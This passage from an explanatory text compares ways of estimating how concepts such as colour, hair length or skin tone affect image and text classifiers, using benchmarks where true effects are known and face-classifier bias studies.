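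Averaging a classifier's output over these images for each sex and taking the difference would estimate the effect of sex with hair colour held fixed. Because $P_a$ weights each hair colour by its share of the collection, stratification estimates the same quantity from the original photographs. Both methods need labels for the confounders and photographs of every combination, but the generated images add the flow's own errors, so stratification is simpler for estimating a single average effect.

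Rebalanced images could still be useful for training an editor. Dance and colleagues caution that an image produced by the flow is not a counterfactual of the original photograph. The flow gives the group the right mix of hair colours but doesn't determine what a particular person would have looked like.

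## Tests in which the true effect is known

A researcher who draws images with a program, or pastes the concept into them, can compute the concept's true effect and compare every estimate with it. This isn't possible with ordinary photographs, so nobody can check how much error remains in an estimate after a correction. Goyal and colleagues computed the true effect for three sets of images and approximated it for a fourth. They compared Dec-CaCE (which decodes random codes with and without the concept), EncDec-CaCE (which compares a real image with a decoded version in which the concept has changed), ConExp and TCAV.

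### Coloured bars

In the first test, the class is a bar's orientation and the concept is the bar's colour. Goyal and colleagues trained a small network on each of four sets of images with different shares of red bars.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | ConExp | Dec-CaCE | TCAV | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
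| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Dec-CaCE is within 0.05 of the truth in every row. ConExp is too high in every row, by between 0.21 and 0.50.

ConExp gives almost no information about these networks. If the test images have the same colour proportions as the training images, ConExp for a classifier that makes no mistakes is the difference between the share of red bars that are horizontal and the share of green bars that are. This difference can be calculated from the labels before any network is trained. It is 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in the four rows, close to the ConExp values in the table.

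Even so, ConExp ranks the four rows correctly. The networks relied more on colour when it was a better guide to orientation, so the true effect rises with the same correlation that inflates ConExp.

A TCAV score is a share of images, not an effect size, so the TCAV column has to be read differently. TCAV still fails as a ranking. In another set, with red at 90% and 10%, the network ignored colour but had a TCAV score of 1.0, higher than the 0.96 for two networks that did use colour.

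The EncDec-CaCE estimate is only about half of the true effect in the last two rows and a tenth of it in the second. Both VAE methods use the same decoder, so a decoder that ignored the colour label would have made both estimates too low. The error more likely comes from the codes that the encoder infers from real images, or from using the original image as the baseline.

### Coloured digits

In the second test, the class is a handwritten digit and the concept is its colour, assigned to the nearest of 13 colours. Each digit has a typical colour, and the colours of its images vary around it with a spread $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, the colour almost identifies the digit. The effect is the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities, which can't exceed about 0.2.

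| $\sigma$ | True effect | ConExp | Dec-CaCE | TCAV | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.154 | 0.097 | 0.160 | 0.099 |
| 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.155 | 0.093 |
| 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.079 | 0.152 | 0.080 |
| 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.070 | 0.152 | 0.071 |
| 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.139 | 0.065 |
| 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.065 | 0.130 | 0.066 |
| 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.117 | 0.062 |

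Both VAE estimates are within 0.005 of the true effect, always slightly above it. They may be too high because they average absolute values, so random changes from decoding raise the average instead of cancelling out.

ConExp is 1.6 to 2.1 times too large, but it ranks all seven networks correctly, including the close pair at 0.040 and 0.045. TCAV reverses that one pair. ConExp's error is nearly constant, between 0.058 and 0.069, so it mostly cancels when networks are compared.

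Goyal and colleagues also found that a deep classifier relied on colour more than simpler ones did. Replacing a fully connected VAE encoder with a convolutional one, which suits images better, brought their estimates 8% to 49% closer to the true effects.

### Objects pasted into bathrooms and showers

In the third test the class is the scene, bathroom or shower, and the concept is the pasted object.

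| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | ConExp | Dec-CaCE | TCAV | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.230 | 0.154 | 0.723 | 0.078 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.490 | 0.310 | 0.944 | 0.291 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.988 | 0.262 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 0.651 | 1.000 | 0.345 |

Dec-CaCE is again the most accurate, with errors of up to 0.061. EncDec-CaCE underestimates the effect in the last row by half and ranks the second and third rows in the wrong order. ConExp ranks all four rows correctly and is closer to the true effect than EncDec-CaCE in the last two. An interventional estimate can therefore be worse than a plain comparison of averages at both ranking effects and measuring their size.

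Each of these tests measures one concept in several classifiers, and none ranks several concepts in one classifier, so the results are better evidence that ConExp inflates effects than that it misranks concepts. A comparison across tests suggests how misranking could happen. Colour in the 98%/2% bars has a true effect of 0.47 and a ConExp of 0.97, while the object in the 99%/1% scenes has a true effect of 0.694 and a ConExp of 0.841. ConExp puts colour first, although the object has the larger effect. These concepts come from different classifiers and wouldn't be ranked together in practice, but the error in ConExp clearly varies, even though it was nearly constant for the digits.

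### Blond hair

The last test measures the effect of blond hair on classifiers that sort CelebA faces into women and men. It uses the effect of StarGAN edits in place of the exact effect.

| Blond women / blond men | StarGAN | ConExp | Dec-CaCE | TCAV | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.755 | 0.050 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.376 | 0.209 | 0.953 | 0.174 |
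| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.642 | 0.479 | 0.978 | 0.474 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.706 | 0.537 | 1.000 | 0.440 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.752 | 0.585 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

EncDec-CaCE, the weaker VAE method on bars and scenes, is never more than 0.010 from the StarGAN figures here, while Dec-CaCE is up to 0.089 away. This agreement may overstate the accuracy of EncDec-CaCE, because the StarGAN figures come from the same procedure with a different image editor. Both sets of figures could therefore share an error from using the original photograph as the baseline.

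The 95%/5% and 98%/2% rows show the same problem. StarGAN and EncDec-CaCE estimate a slightly larger effect for 95%/5%, while Dec-CaCE and ConExp estimate a larger one for 98%/2%. Without the exact effects for comparison, it is impossible to tell which order is correct.

### Rewritten restaurant reviews

A test of the same kind exists for text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews, changing one concept and keeping everything else the same. For example, a review that complained of a rude waiter would praise a friendly one. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is positive, negative or absent. The collection grew from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and the majority label matched the requested change in 99% of the edits they checked.

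The rewrites directly give the average effect of each concept on a classifier. Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict ratings from one to five stars and compared its responses with those of human readers.

| Negative to positive | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
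| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the concepts as people did, but it responded considerably more to service and ambiance.

To score explanation methods, Abraham and colleagues used effects on individual reviews:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\, x') \in D} \text{Dist}\big( f(x') - f(x),\ \hat{\tau}(x) \big)$$

Here $x$ is a review, $x'$ is its rewritten version, $f$ returns the scores for the five ratings, and $\hat{\tau}(x)$ is a method's estimate of the effect on that review. The paper uses three distances, which compare the direction of the two effects, their size, or both.

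Most methods, including ConExp and TCAV, did not beat a simple baseline. In place of the rewritten text, the baseline uses another original review with the same predicted labels. Only two methods equalled it on any of the three distances. One was a regression on all the concept labels, and the other removed a concept from the model's internal representation.

The winning baseline is a form of matching, so it too is an observational estimate, but unlike ConExp, it holds the other concepts fixed. ConExp is also at a disadvantage in the scoring because it returns the same number for every review, so its error would be above zero even if its average were exactly right.

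The rewrites are also imperfect counterfactuals. Many rewriters changed only part of a review, but many others changed most of the text, so some of the "true" effects probably include the effect of new wording.

### Generated reviews against matched ones

Gat and colleagues used the same reviews to compare matching with counterfactuals written by a language model. They tested five classifiers and averaged the error over 24 kinds of change and the three distances. They also repeated each method with ten counterfactuals or matches per review instead of one.

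| Source of the comparison text | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by a learned measure of similarity | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on predicted labels (the earlier baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
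| Match on the propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Generation did much better than matching. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of rewrites that served as the ground truth, but ChatGPT without examples did nearly as well.

Ten random reviews gave a smaller error than a single review matched on labels. Much of the error in a single match therefore comes from the quirks of that review rather than from confounding. Such errors would largely cancel in an average over many reviews, so the table probably exaggerates how badly matching would estimate CaCE. The error also depends on the pool of candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the pool, their learned measure usually selected them, and the error fell to 0.09.

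A repeat of the comparison used tweets, with the writer's age, gender and job as the concepts. Generation again had the lower error, 0.39 against about 0.59 for the best of the matching methods. The setup favoured generation, because GPT-4 wrote the "true" counterfactuals and ChatGPT, a related model, wrote the ones under test. The matching methods were also limited to tweets about a different subject.

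The 2026 benchmark by Toker and colleagues, on which matching did best overall, instead gets the true effect from generated text. A fully specified causal model supplies the concepts, and a language model turns them into text with its randomness switched off. Rerunning the process with one concept changed gives an exact counterfactual, so no human or machine editor has to approximate it.

All of these results concern text. A language model can change the description of a waiter in a review and copy the rest word for word, but it is harder to change one feature of a face in an image without altering others. The advantage of generated counterfactuals may therefore be smaller for images.

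### A correlation that reverses between training and test

Image tests from 2026 come closer to showing that observational estimates can be wrong in direction as well as size. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew simple images with pairs of features, such as squares and circles or red and green rectangles. They trained OpenFlamingo, which takes images and text and produces text, to call each image "positive" or "negative".

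The true effects were measured on 200 images in which all four combinations of the two features were equally common. The features are independent in these images, so the difference between average outputs equals CaCE.

Their own method resembles TCAV. CLIP labels the images for each concept, and a regression finds the concept's direction in the model's activations. The score is the average slope of the model's output along that direction. The competing method correlates CLIP's labels with the model's outputs, without using the model's internals.

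When the training and test images had similar correlations, both methods tracked the true effects, and the simple correlation did slightly better. For the concept-vector method, the correlation with the true effects was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The method failed for the other two pairs, which were about position (left or right, top or bottom).

Janizek and colleagues then made the test harder for the six remaining pairs. In training, feature A appeared in every positive image and no negative one, while feature B appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones. A model that uses B should therefore learn to treat it as a sign that an image is negative. In the test images, A was as reliable as before, but B appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones.

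| Share of models given the expected sign | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors | 98% | 92% |
| Correlation with the output | 100% | 18% |

The distortion formula explains the failure. In the test images, A is 60 percentage points more common when B is present, so the ConExp of B is B's own effect plus 0.6 times A's effect. B therefore looks helpful when its negative effect is less than 60% as large as A's positive effect.

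The result counts against raw correlations more than against observational estimates in general. The test images include A without B and B without A, so stratifying by A would have removed the distortion. The scoring was also lenient, because any negative number for B counted as correct. A alone predicts the training labels perfectly, so some models may have barely used B.

### A hundred concepts and one classifier

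In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested many concepts at once. They used a program to draw small images of coloured shapes from 16 settings, and attached 100 concepts to the images. Only 15 of the concepts influence the picture. The other 85 have no effect on any classifier, but 60 of them have a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15.

They defined a concept's true importance as the share of the variance in a layer's activations $H$ that comes from setting the concept $z$ to its different values:

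$$\text{Importance}(z) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H \mid do(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

This is an interventional quantity, but unlike CaCE, it has no sign. It can also rank concepts differently because it depends on how common each concept is. A concept that has effect $b$ on the output and appears in a share $p$ of the images contributes $b^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance. A concept with an effect of 0.5 in 5% of the images contributes 0.012, and one with an effect of 0.3 in half of them contributes 0.023.

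All the methods tested are observational. ICON, the new method, finds the combinations of labels that vary most closely with the activations, then divides the explained variance among the labels. When two labels could explain the same variance, ICON assigns all of it to the stronger one. The other seven methods include concept vectors, linear probes (classifiers that predict a concept from the activations) and several kinds of regression.

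Each method received 500 images and 30 concepts for each of 90 classifiers. Rane and colleagues scored the results from 0, for exact agreement with the true importances, to 1, for complete disagreement. In the two layers before the output, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best other method in each layer.

Some methods gave irrelevant concepts much more importance as correlation increased. As correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, that importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes and 8 to 16 for regressions on one concept at a time. For ICON the factor was 1.0 to 1.2. Regressions on all the labels together also showed no such growth, but even without correlation they gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did.

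ICON's advantage disappeared at the output, where concept effects are defined. ICON scored 0.15 there, and a regression on all the labels scored 0.14, with each concept's importance measured by how much the fit worsened when that concept was left out. Ordinary adjustment was enough for a single output when the concepts that mattered were labeled.

The design suits ICON in one respect. The concepts that influence the image are independent of each other, so any concept correlated with one of them has no effect of its own, and ICON is right to reject it. If two real causes were correlated, as makeup and lipstick may be for a face classifier, ICON would understate the effect of the weaker one by giving all the shared variance to the stronger.

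#### Inserted artefacts in skin images

Rane and colleagues ran a second test on photographs of skin lesions. They added the dark circular border of a microscope lens to a share of the melanoma images, ranging from 0% to 90%, and trained a network on each version. ICON's estimate of the border's importance to the network's output rose with that share, from about 0% to 43%.

They then took the network that had never seen the border and tested it on images in which the border's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation, ICON gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The share from a linear probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network was the same each time.

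Rane and colleagues take the true importance to be zero here because the network could not have learned to use a border it had never seen. That is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but a concept effect could still exist because a dark border covers part of the picture and an unfamiliar object can change a network's output. Only adding the border to images and measuring the change in output would show whether there is an effect.

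### Classifiers with a built-in reliance

Training on biased images doesn't determine how much a network will rely on the bias, as the bars showed, so some benchmarks test only whether a method can find the shortcut. In the "Square" images that *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but networks learn to use the brightness of the background, which covers more pixels. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reuses these images and adds photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, with training images chosen so that only the fireboats spray water. Both papers test methods that search for an image that changes the decision, not methods that estimate an average effect.

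Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, avoid the uncertainty by assembling each classifier from parts. An object detector first scores the image for, say, a bird. A second network checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If the attribute is absent, the bird score is reduced by a fixed fraction $\alpha$. (The paper calls $\alpha$ a multiplication factor, but higher values mean stronger reliance, so it must be the fraction removed.) The 130 classifiers built this way cover 18 types of reliance, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

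The reliance is exact only for the concept as the second network detects it. A "beach" classifier responds to whatever that network detects as a beach, which may include palm trees or bright sand.

#### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

Li and colleagues built an agent, SAIA, to find these reliances. A language model proposes an attribute, writes code to generate or edit images with and without it, and runs the classifier on them. When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate check generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the scores don't separate well enough, the agent analyzes the failures and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

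The main measure is how often a description correctly predicts whether the classifier will give an image a high or low score. SAIA improved over successive rounds and did better than three alternatives: an agent without the self-check, the best of ten such agents, and a method that uses only the highest-scoring images. The last method is observational, so its worse performance is some evidence that intervening helps.

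SAIA's advantage is smaller on a second measure, in which a language model compared pairs of descriptions with the true reliance. For strong reliance ($\alpha = 0.9$), the model chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

Another ten classifiers relied on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five classifiers that required both for a high score, such as one for a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. For a bench classifier that responded to either wood or beaches, it concluded that the classifier responded to traditional park benches in natural settings, which are often wooden. Without the self-check, the agent never found both attributes.

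One experiment tested the effect of a biased image generator. The classifier detected neckties and relied on the wearer being a man. Li and colleagues changed "a person" to "a man" in the agent's requests, in a share of cases that ranged from none to all. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly produced men, because few images of women were available to show that gender mattered. SAIA's descriptions were also less accurate for unusual reliances, such as an apron classifier's reliance on the wearer being a man.

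These results concern whether a description is correct, not how large an effect is or how several effects rank. SAIA's success therefore doesn't show that the same edits would give a correct CaCE for each attribute.

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two ordinary models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and checked its findings on real photographs. The table gives the difference in average score between images with and without the attribute.

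| Model, object and attribute | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, pedestrian, crosswalk | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist, viewing angle | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, teacher, classroom | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist, laboratory | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Every difference has the same direction in real photographs and generated images, but the sizes differ. For YOLOv8, the difference is two to five times as large on real photographs. Street photographs with a crosswalk may also show pedestrians closer or more clearly, which would inflate the difference, or YOLOv8 may respond less to a generated crosswalk than to a real one. The true effects are unknown for these models, so the figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

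## Face classifiers on which the two approaches disagree

When observational and interventional estimates disagree about real people's faces, there is no known effect to check them against, so researchers have to look for possible errors in each. In one case, results from photographs of politicians suggested that skin colour affects the errors of gender classifiers, while results from synthetic faces suggested that hair length does instead. In another, estimates from concept vectors and edited photographs matched for noses and smiles but differed on how eyebrows affect whether a classifier labels a face attractive.

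### Photographs of parliamentarians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of 1,270 politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, and the three darkest types counted as dark. The table shows the share of each group that three commercial systems assigned to the wrong gender.

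| System | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned women | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were of similar quality and included people of both skin colours. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the dark-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. Differences in picture quality between countries therefore can't fully explain the gap.

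Skin colour and continent are closely correlated in the benchmark. Only about 27 of the African politicians were light-skinned women, all of them South African, and only about 8 of the Europeans were dark-skinned women. Comparing the women by skin colour is therefore nearly the same as comparing African with Nordic women, who may also differ in hairstyle, makeup and facial structure. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that darker skin might not be fully responsible for the errors, because it may go with facial shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the systems' training data.

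### Building grids of synthetic faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted faces in which skin tone varied independently of hair length and gender. They used the face generator StyleGAN2 and proceeded as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random faces and pay people to rate each one for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looks.
2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the code. The model gives a direction in which the attribute increases.
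3. Adjust the directions so that moving along one of them leaves the predictions for the other attributes unchanged.
4. Take a random code and move it to a point where the predicted skin tone, hair length and gender are all neutral. From there, generate a face for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
5. Repeat step 4 to make 1,000 grids of eight faces, and have people rate all 8,000 images.

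Each face in a grid is

$$I = G(z_0 + s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + s_3 v_3)$$

where $G$ is the generator, $z_0$ is the neutral code and the $v$ terms are the three adjusted directions. Each $s$ takes one of two values, which gives the eight combinations.

The adjustment in step 3 matters because the original directions overlap. Suppose the directions for hair length and gender, $n_h$ and $n_g$, have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. Moving the code one unit along $n_h$ then also changes the predicted gender by 0.6. Moving it by $n_h - 0.6\,n_g$ changes the predicted hair length by 0.64 and leaves the predicted gender unchanged. Before Balakrishnan and colleagues made this adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The adjustment applies only to what the linear models predict, so a face can still change in other ways.

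The human ratings guard against some of these errors. If the generator was supposed to draw a woman but the raters saw a man, Balakrishnan and colleagues counted the face as a man's. They used people rather than an existing classifier because a classifier's ratings could bring back the correlations they were trying to remove. Five people rated each attribute of each image, and collecting the 520,000 ratings took about ten hours.

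They then discarded faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713. Removing children and teenagers, for a fairer comparison with politicians, left 5,335. If these removals had been random, only about 4% of the grids would have kept all eight faces. The real share was probably higher, because faces from the same grid tend to be similar in age, but many comparisons no longer had an exact match. The analysis therefore relied on regression as well as the design of the grids.

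### Hair length instead of skin tone

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, a dataset with a better balance of races, ages and genders. On their own copy of the parliamentarian portraits, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

On the synthetic faces, there was no consistent difference between light and dark skin. Women with short hair had more errors than women with longer hair, while hair length made almost no difference for men. To adjust for the remaining differences between faces, they fitted a logistic regression,

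$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gets a face's gender wrong and the $x_j$ are 17 yes-or-no variables that record the ratings. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had marked effects on error. The effect of skin colour was negligible.

The disagreement is attributed mainly to the correlation between skin colour and hair length in the portraits. The results from the portraits would support adding pictures of dark-skinned women to the training data, while those from the synthetic faces would support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children, teenagers and perhaps older people.

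These repairs overlap in practice. New photographs of dark-skinned women would include many with short hair, so they could reduce the errors even if skin colour were irrelevant. They would also add facial features and makeup styles that photographs of short-haired women from elsewhere might lack. An engineer who trusted the synthetic result completely could miss those features.

### Effects on errors and effects on scores

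The regression estimates effects on the probability of a mistake, whereas CaCE measures the effect on the classifier's output, and the two can differ greatly. If longer hair raises the probability of the answer "woman" by 0.1 on every face, errors fall by 10 percentage points for women and rise by 10 for men. In a collection with equal numbers of each, the average effect on error is zero, even though the classifier relies on hair length.

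Because the regression gives each attribute one effect for everyone, a negligible coefficient for skin colour could hide the same kind of cancellation. If dark skin pushed the output towards "man", it would increase errors on women and reduce them on men. The comparisons within groups make this less likely. Among women with longer hair, for example, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no significant difference in error between light and dark skin.

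### What the generator added

Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which is strong evidence that a face is male and so could cancel the effect of the longer hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is probably why their classifiers did not make more errors on long-haired men. The regression could partly correct for facial hair because it was among the rated attributes, but the simple comparison of error rates could not.

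Earrings are a more serious problem for the conclusion about skin. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. A classifier that uses earrings as a sign of a woman would do better on these images than it would without the earrings. If dark skin raised the error rate on women by 5 percentage points, and earrings lowered it by 10 points and appeared on half of the dark-skinned women, the two effects would cancel and skin tone would seem not to matter.

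The synthetic faces may also lack the features that cause errors in photographs. Most people in StyleGAN2's training set were white, and its random faces tended to look white too. If the skin-tone direction mainly darkened these faces, the grids would test the effect of skin colour but not of facial structures more common among African women. If it also changed facial structure, the estimate would combine both effects. The raters did not record facial structure, so the regression can't distinguish these possibilities.

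Skin-tone effects can also differ between generated faces and photographs. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examines models that score how appealing an image is. Their measured sensitivity to skin lightness was −0.211 on generated faces, which suggested a large effect, and +0.032 on real photographs. The paper attributes the first result to how the generator rendered skin. These models are not gender classifiers, but the reversal is a reason to repeat skin-tone tests on photographs.

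Balakrishnan and colleagues tested research models because companies can change commercial systems at any time, which would prevent others from repeating the test. The research models made the same pattern of errors on the portraits as the commercial systems, but the errors may have had different causes.

### Recoloured photographs of the same kind

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) had already tested a commercial system, IBM's gender classifier as it was in August 2018, on photographs. Most of them worked at IBM. The classifier was correct for 82.5% of dark-skinned women and 98.5% of light-skinned women in their copy of the benchmark.

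Two methods changed the brightness of the skin and left the rest of the portrait unchanged. One added the same amount of brightness to every skin pixel. The other, optimal transport, matched the skin's brightness distribution to that of another person's portrait, and the result looked more natural.

Neither method changed many decisions. In images of 212 dark-skinned women, lightening the skin corrected 5 of the classifier's errors with the first method and 9 with the second. In images of 296 light-skinned women, darkening the skin caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin colour by itself has a minimal effect.

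The more realistic method suggests that skin colour may have a small effect. Lightening the skin of dark-skinned women with this method lowered their average score for "man" (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.003 to 0.071). It corrected the classifier's decision for 9 of these women, or about 4%, while the gap in error rates between dark-skinned and light-skinned women was 16 percentage points. Skin colour could therefore account for up to about a quarter of the gap, if lightening caused no new errors. This is still far less than a simple comparison of the two groups suggests.

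### How much hair length explains

Muthukumar and colleagues also labelled the women's hair as short or long. The table shows how often IBM's classifier was right.

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Error rates are higher for women with short hair in both groups, and short hair is more common among the dark-skinned women. Both must be true for hair length to explain the gap in error rates between the groups. But the gap is still 15 percentage points among women with short hair and 7.5 points among women with long hair.

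For this classifier, reweighting the groups shows that the difference in hair length accounts for less than a third of the accuracy gap. The figures in the table imply an accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women, slightly below the reported totals. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, as in the other group, their accuracy would rise to about 84%, and the gap would shrink from about 15 points to 11. If instead the light-skinned women had short hair as often as the dark-skinned women do, the gap would shrink to 13 points.

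This calculation depends on the cutoff for "short" hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no light-skinned women with short hair in their copy of the benchmark, so they must have used a different cutoff. A finer measure of hair length might explain more of the gap.

Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the hair out of the photographs and trained new classifiers on faces alone. With image features from IBM's system, accuracy was 66.3% for dark-skinned women and 80.6% for light-skinned women. A second set of features was more accurate overall but again did worse on dark-skinned women. They conclude that hair length isn't the cause of the gap. The result shows that a gap can arise without hair, but the original classifier may still use hair, since the new classifiers never saw it and had to rely on other features.

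To find other features that matter, the researchers trained a separate neural network on CelebA and searched for the smallest part of an image that was enough for the network to output "woman". The search picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. Makeup also affected error on the synthetic faces. Makeup and facial structure are therefore plausible causes of the part of the gap that hair length and skin colour don't explain, though neither study edited them separately.

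### A disparity without an effect of skin tone

A classifier can fail dark-skinned women more often even if changing their skin colour would never change its answer. The error rate of a group is

$$E_{\text{group}} = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{group})\, e_s$$

where $s$ is a combination of other attributes and $e_s$ is the error rate for people who have it. Suppose that a classifier misclassifies 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. With the shares of short hair in the table, it misclassifies 19.4% of the dark-skinned women and 14.2% of the light-skinned women.

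The difference of 5.2 points is real, even though hair length causes all of it. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest using estimated effects to predict such disparities in a new population. This requires knowing how common each combination of attributes is in that population.

### Skin tone and race

Skin tone is only one part of what people perceive as race. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* edited race as a whole and did find a disparity. The researchers started with 100 synthetic faces and made six versions of each, male and female, that looked white, Black or East Asian. They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression, and nine people judged whether each of 48,000 pairs of faces showed the same person.

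Three face recognition models made the fewest errors on white faces, and removing the hair from the images gave similar results. This doesn't contradict the finding on skin tone, because the task was different and editing race changes facial structure along with skin colour. The experiment therefore can't show which of these features caused the errors. The researchers acknowledge that their edits sometimes changed other attributes or left visible flaws.

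In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited faces to look more male or female, or to look like another race. They pasted only the edited facial skin back into photographs of people in various occupations, so hair and background stayed the same, then sent the pictures to four commercial services that label image content. The labels changed less with race than with gender. For example, the services returned the label "nurse" more often for more feminine faces. The experiment measured these labels, not errors in identifying gender, so its results don't rule out a service making more gender errors on one race than another.

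Better photographs can also narrow the possible explanations. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 consensual photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, with labels that include skin tone, ancestry and hairstyle. According to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*, tests with the dataset linked some models' lower accuracy on people who use "she/her" pronouns to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. Overlap is still a problem, because dividing the people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, before any division by hairstyle.

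### Eyebrows and noses in an attractiveness classifier

Bjøru and colleagues compared their image edits with TCAV on the classifier that predicts CelebA's "Attractive" label. They edited photographs of young people whom the classifier had labeled unattractive and measured each edit's probability of sufficiency, which is the share of photographs on which it changed the decision. The TCAV score is the share of photographs on which a small step along the concept vector would raise the output. To score the removal of a concept, they reversed the vector.

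| Change | Women: decisions changed | Women: TCAV | Men: decisions changed | Men: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove big nose | 57.4% | 0.745 | 14.7% | 0.714 |
| Add pointy nose | 35.0% | 0.660 | 30.6% | 0.646 |
| Add smile | 24.2% | 0.642 | 18.1% | 0.588 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 17.7% | 0.182 | 10.9% | 0.292 |
| Add stubble | 13.9% | 0.256 | 11.7% | 0.251 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 8.5% | 0.011 | 21.4% | 0.011 |
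| Add arched eyebrows | 3.4% | 0.995 | 0.3% | 0.977 |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.0% | 0.835 | 0.0% | 0.796 |

TCAV ranks adding arched eyebrows first for both women and men, but that edit changed very few decisions. The methods agree that pointy noses and smiles help and that big noses hurt. They disagree even about the direction of the effect for both kinds of eyebrow.

#### Correlated labels

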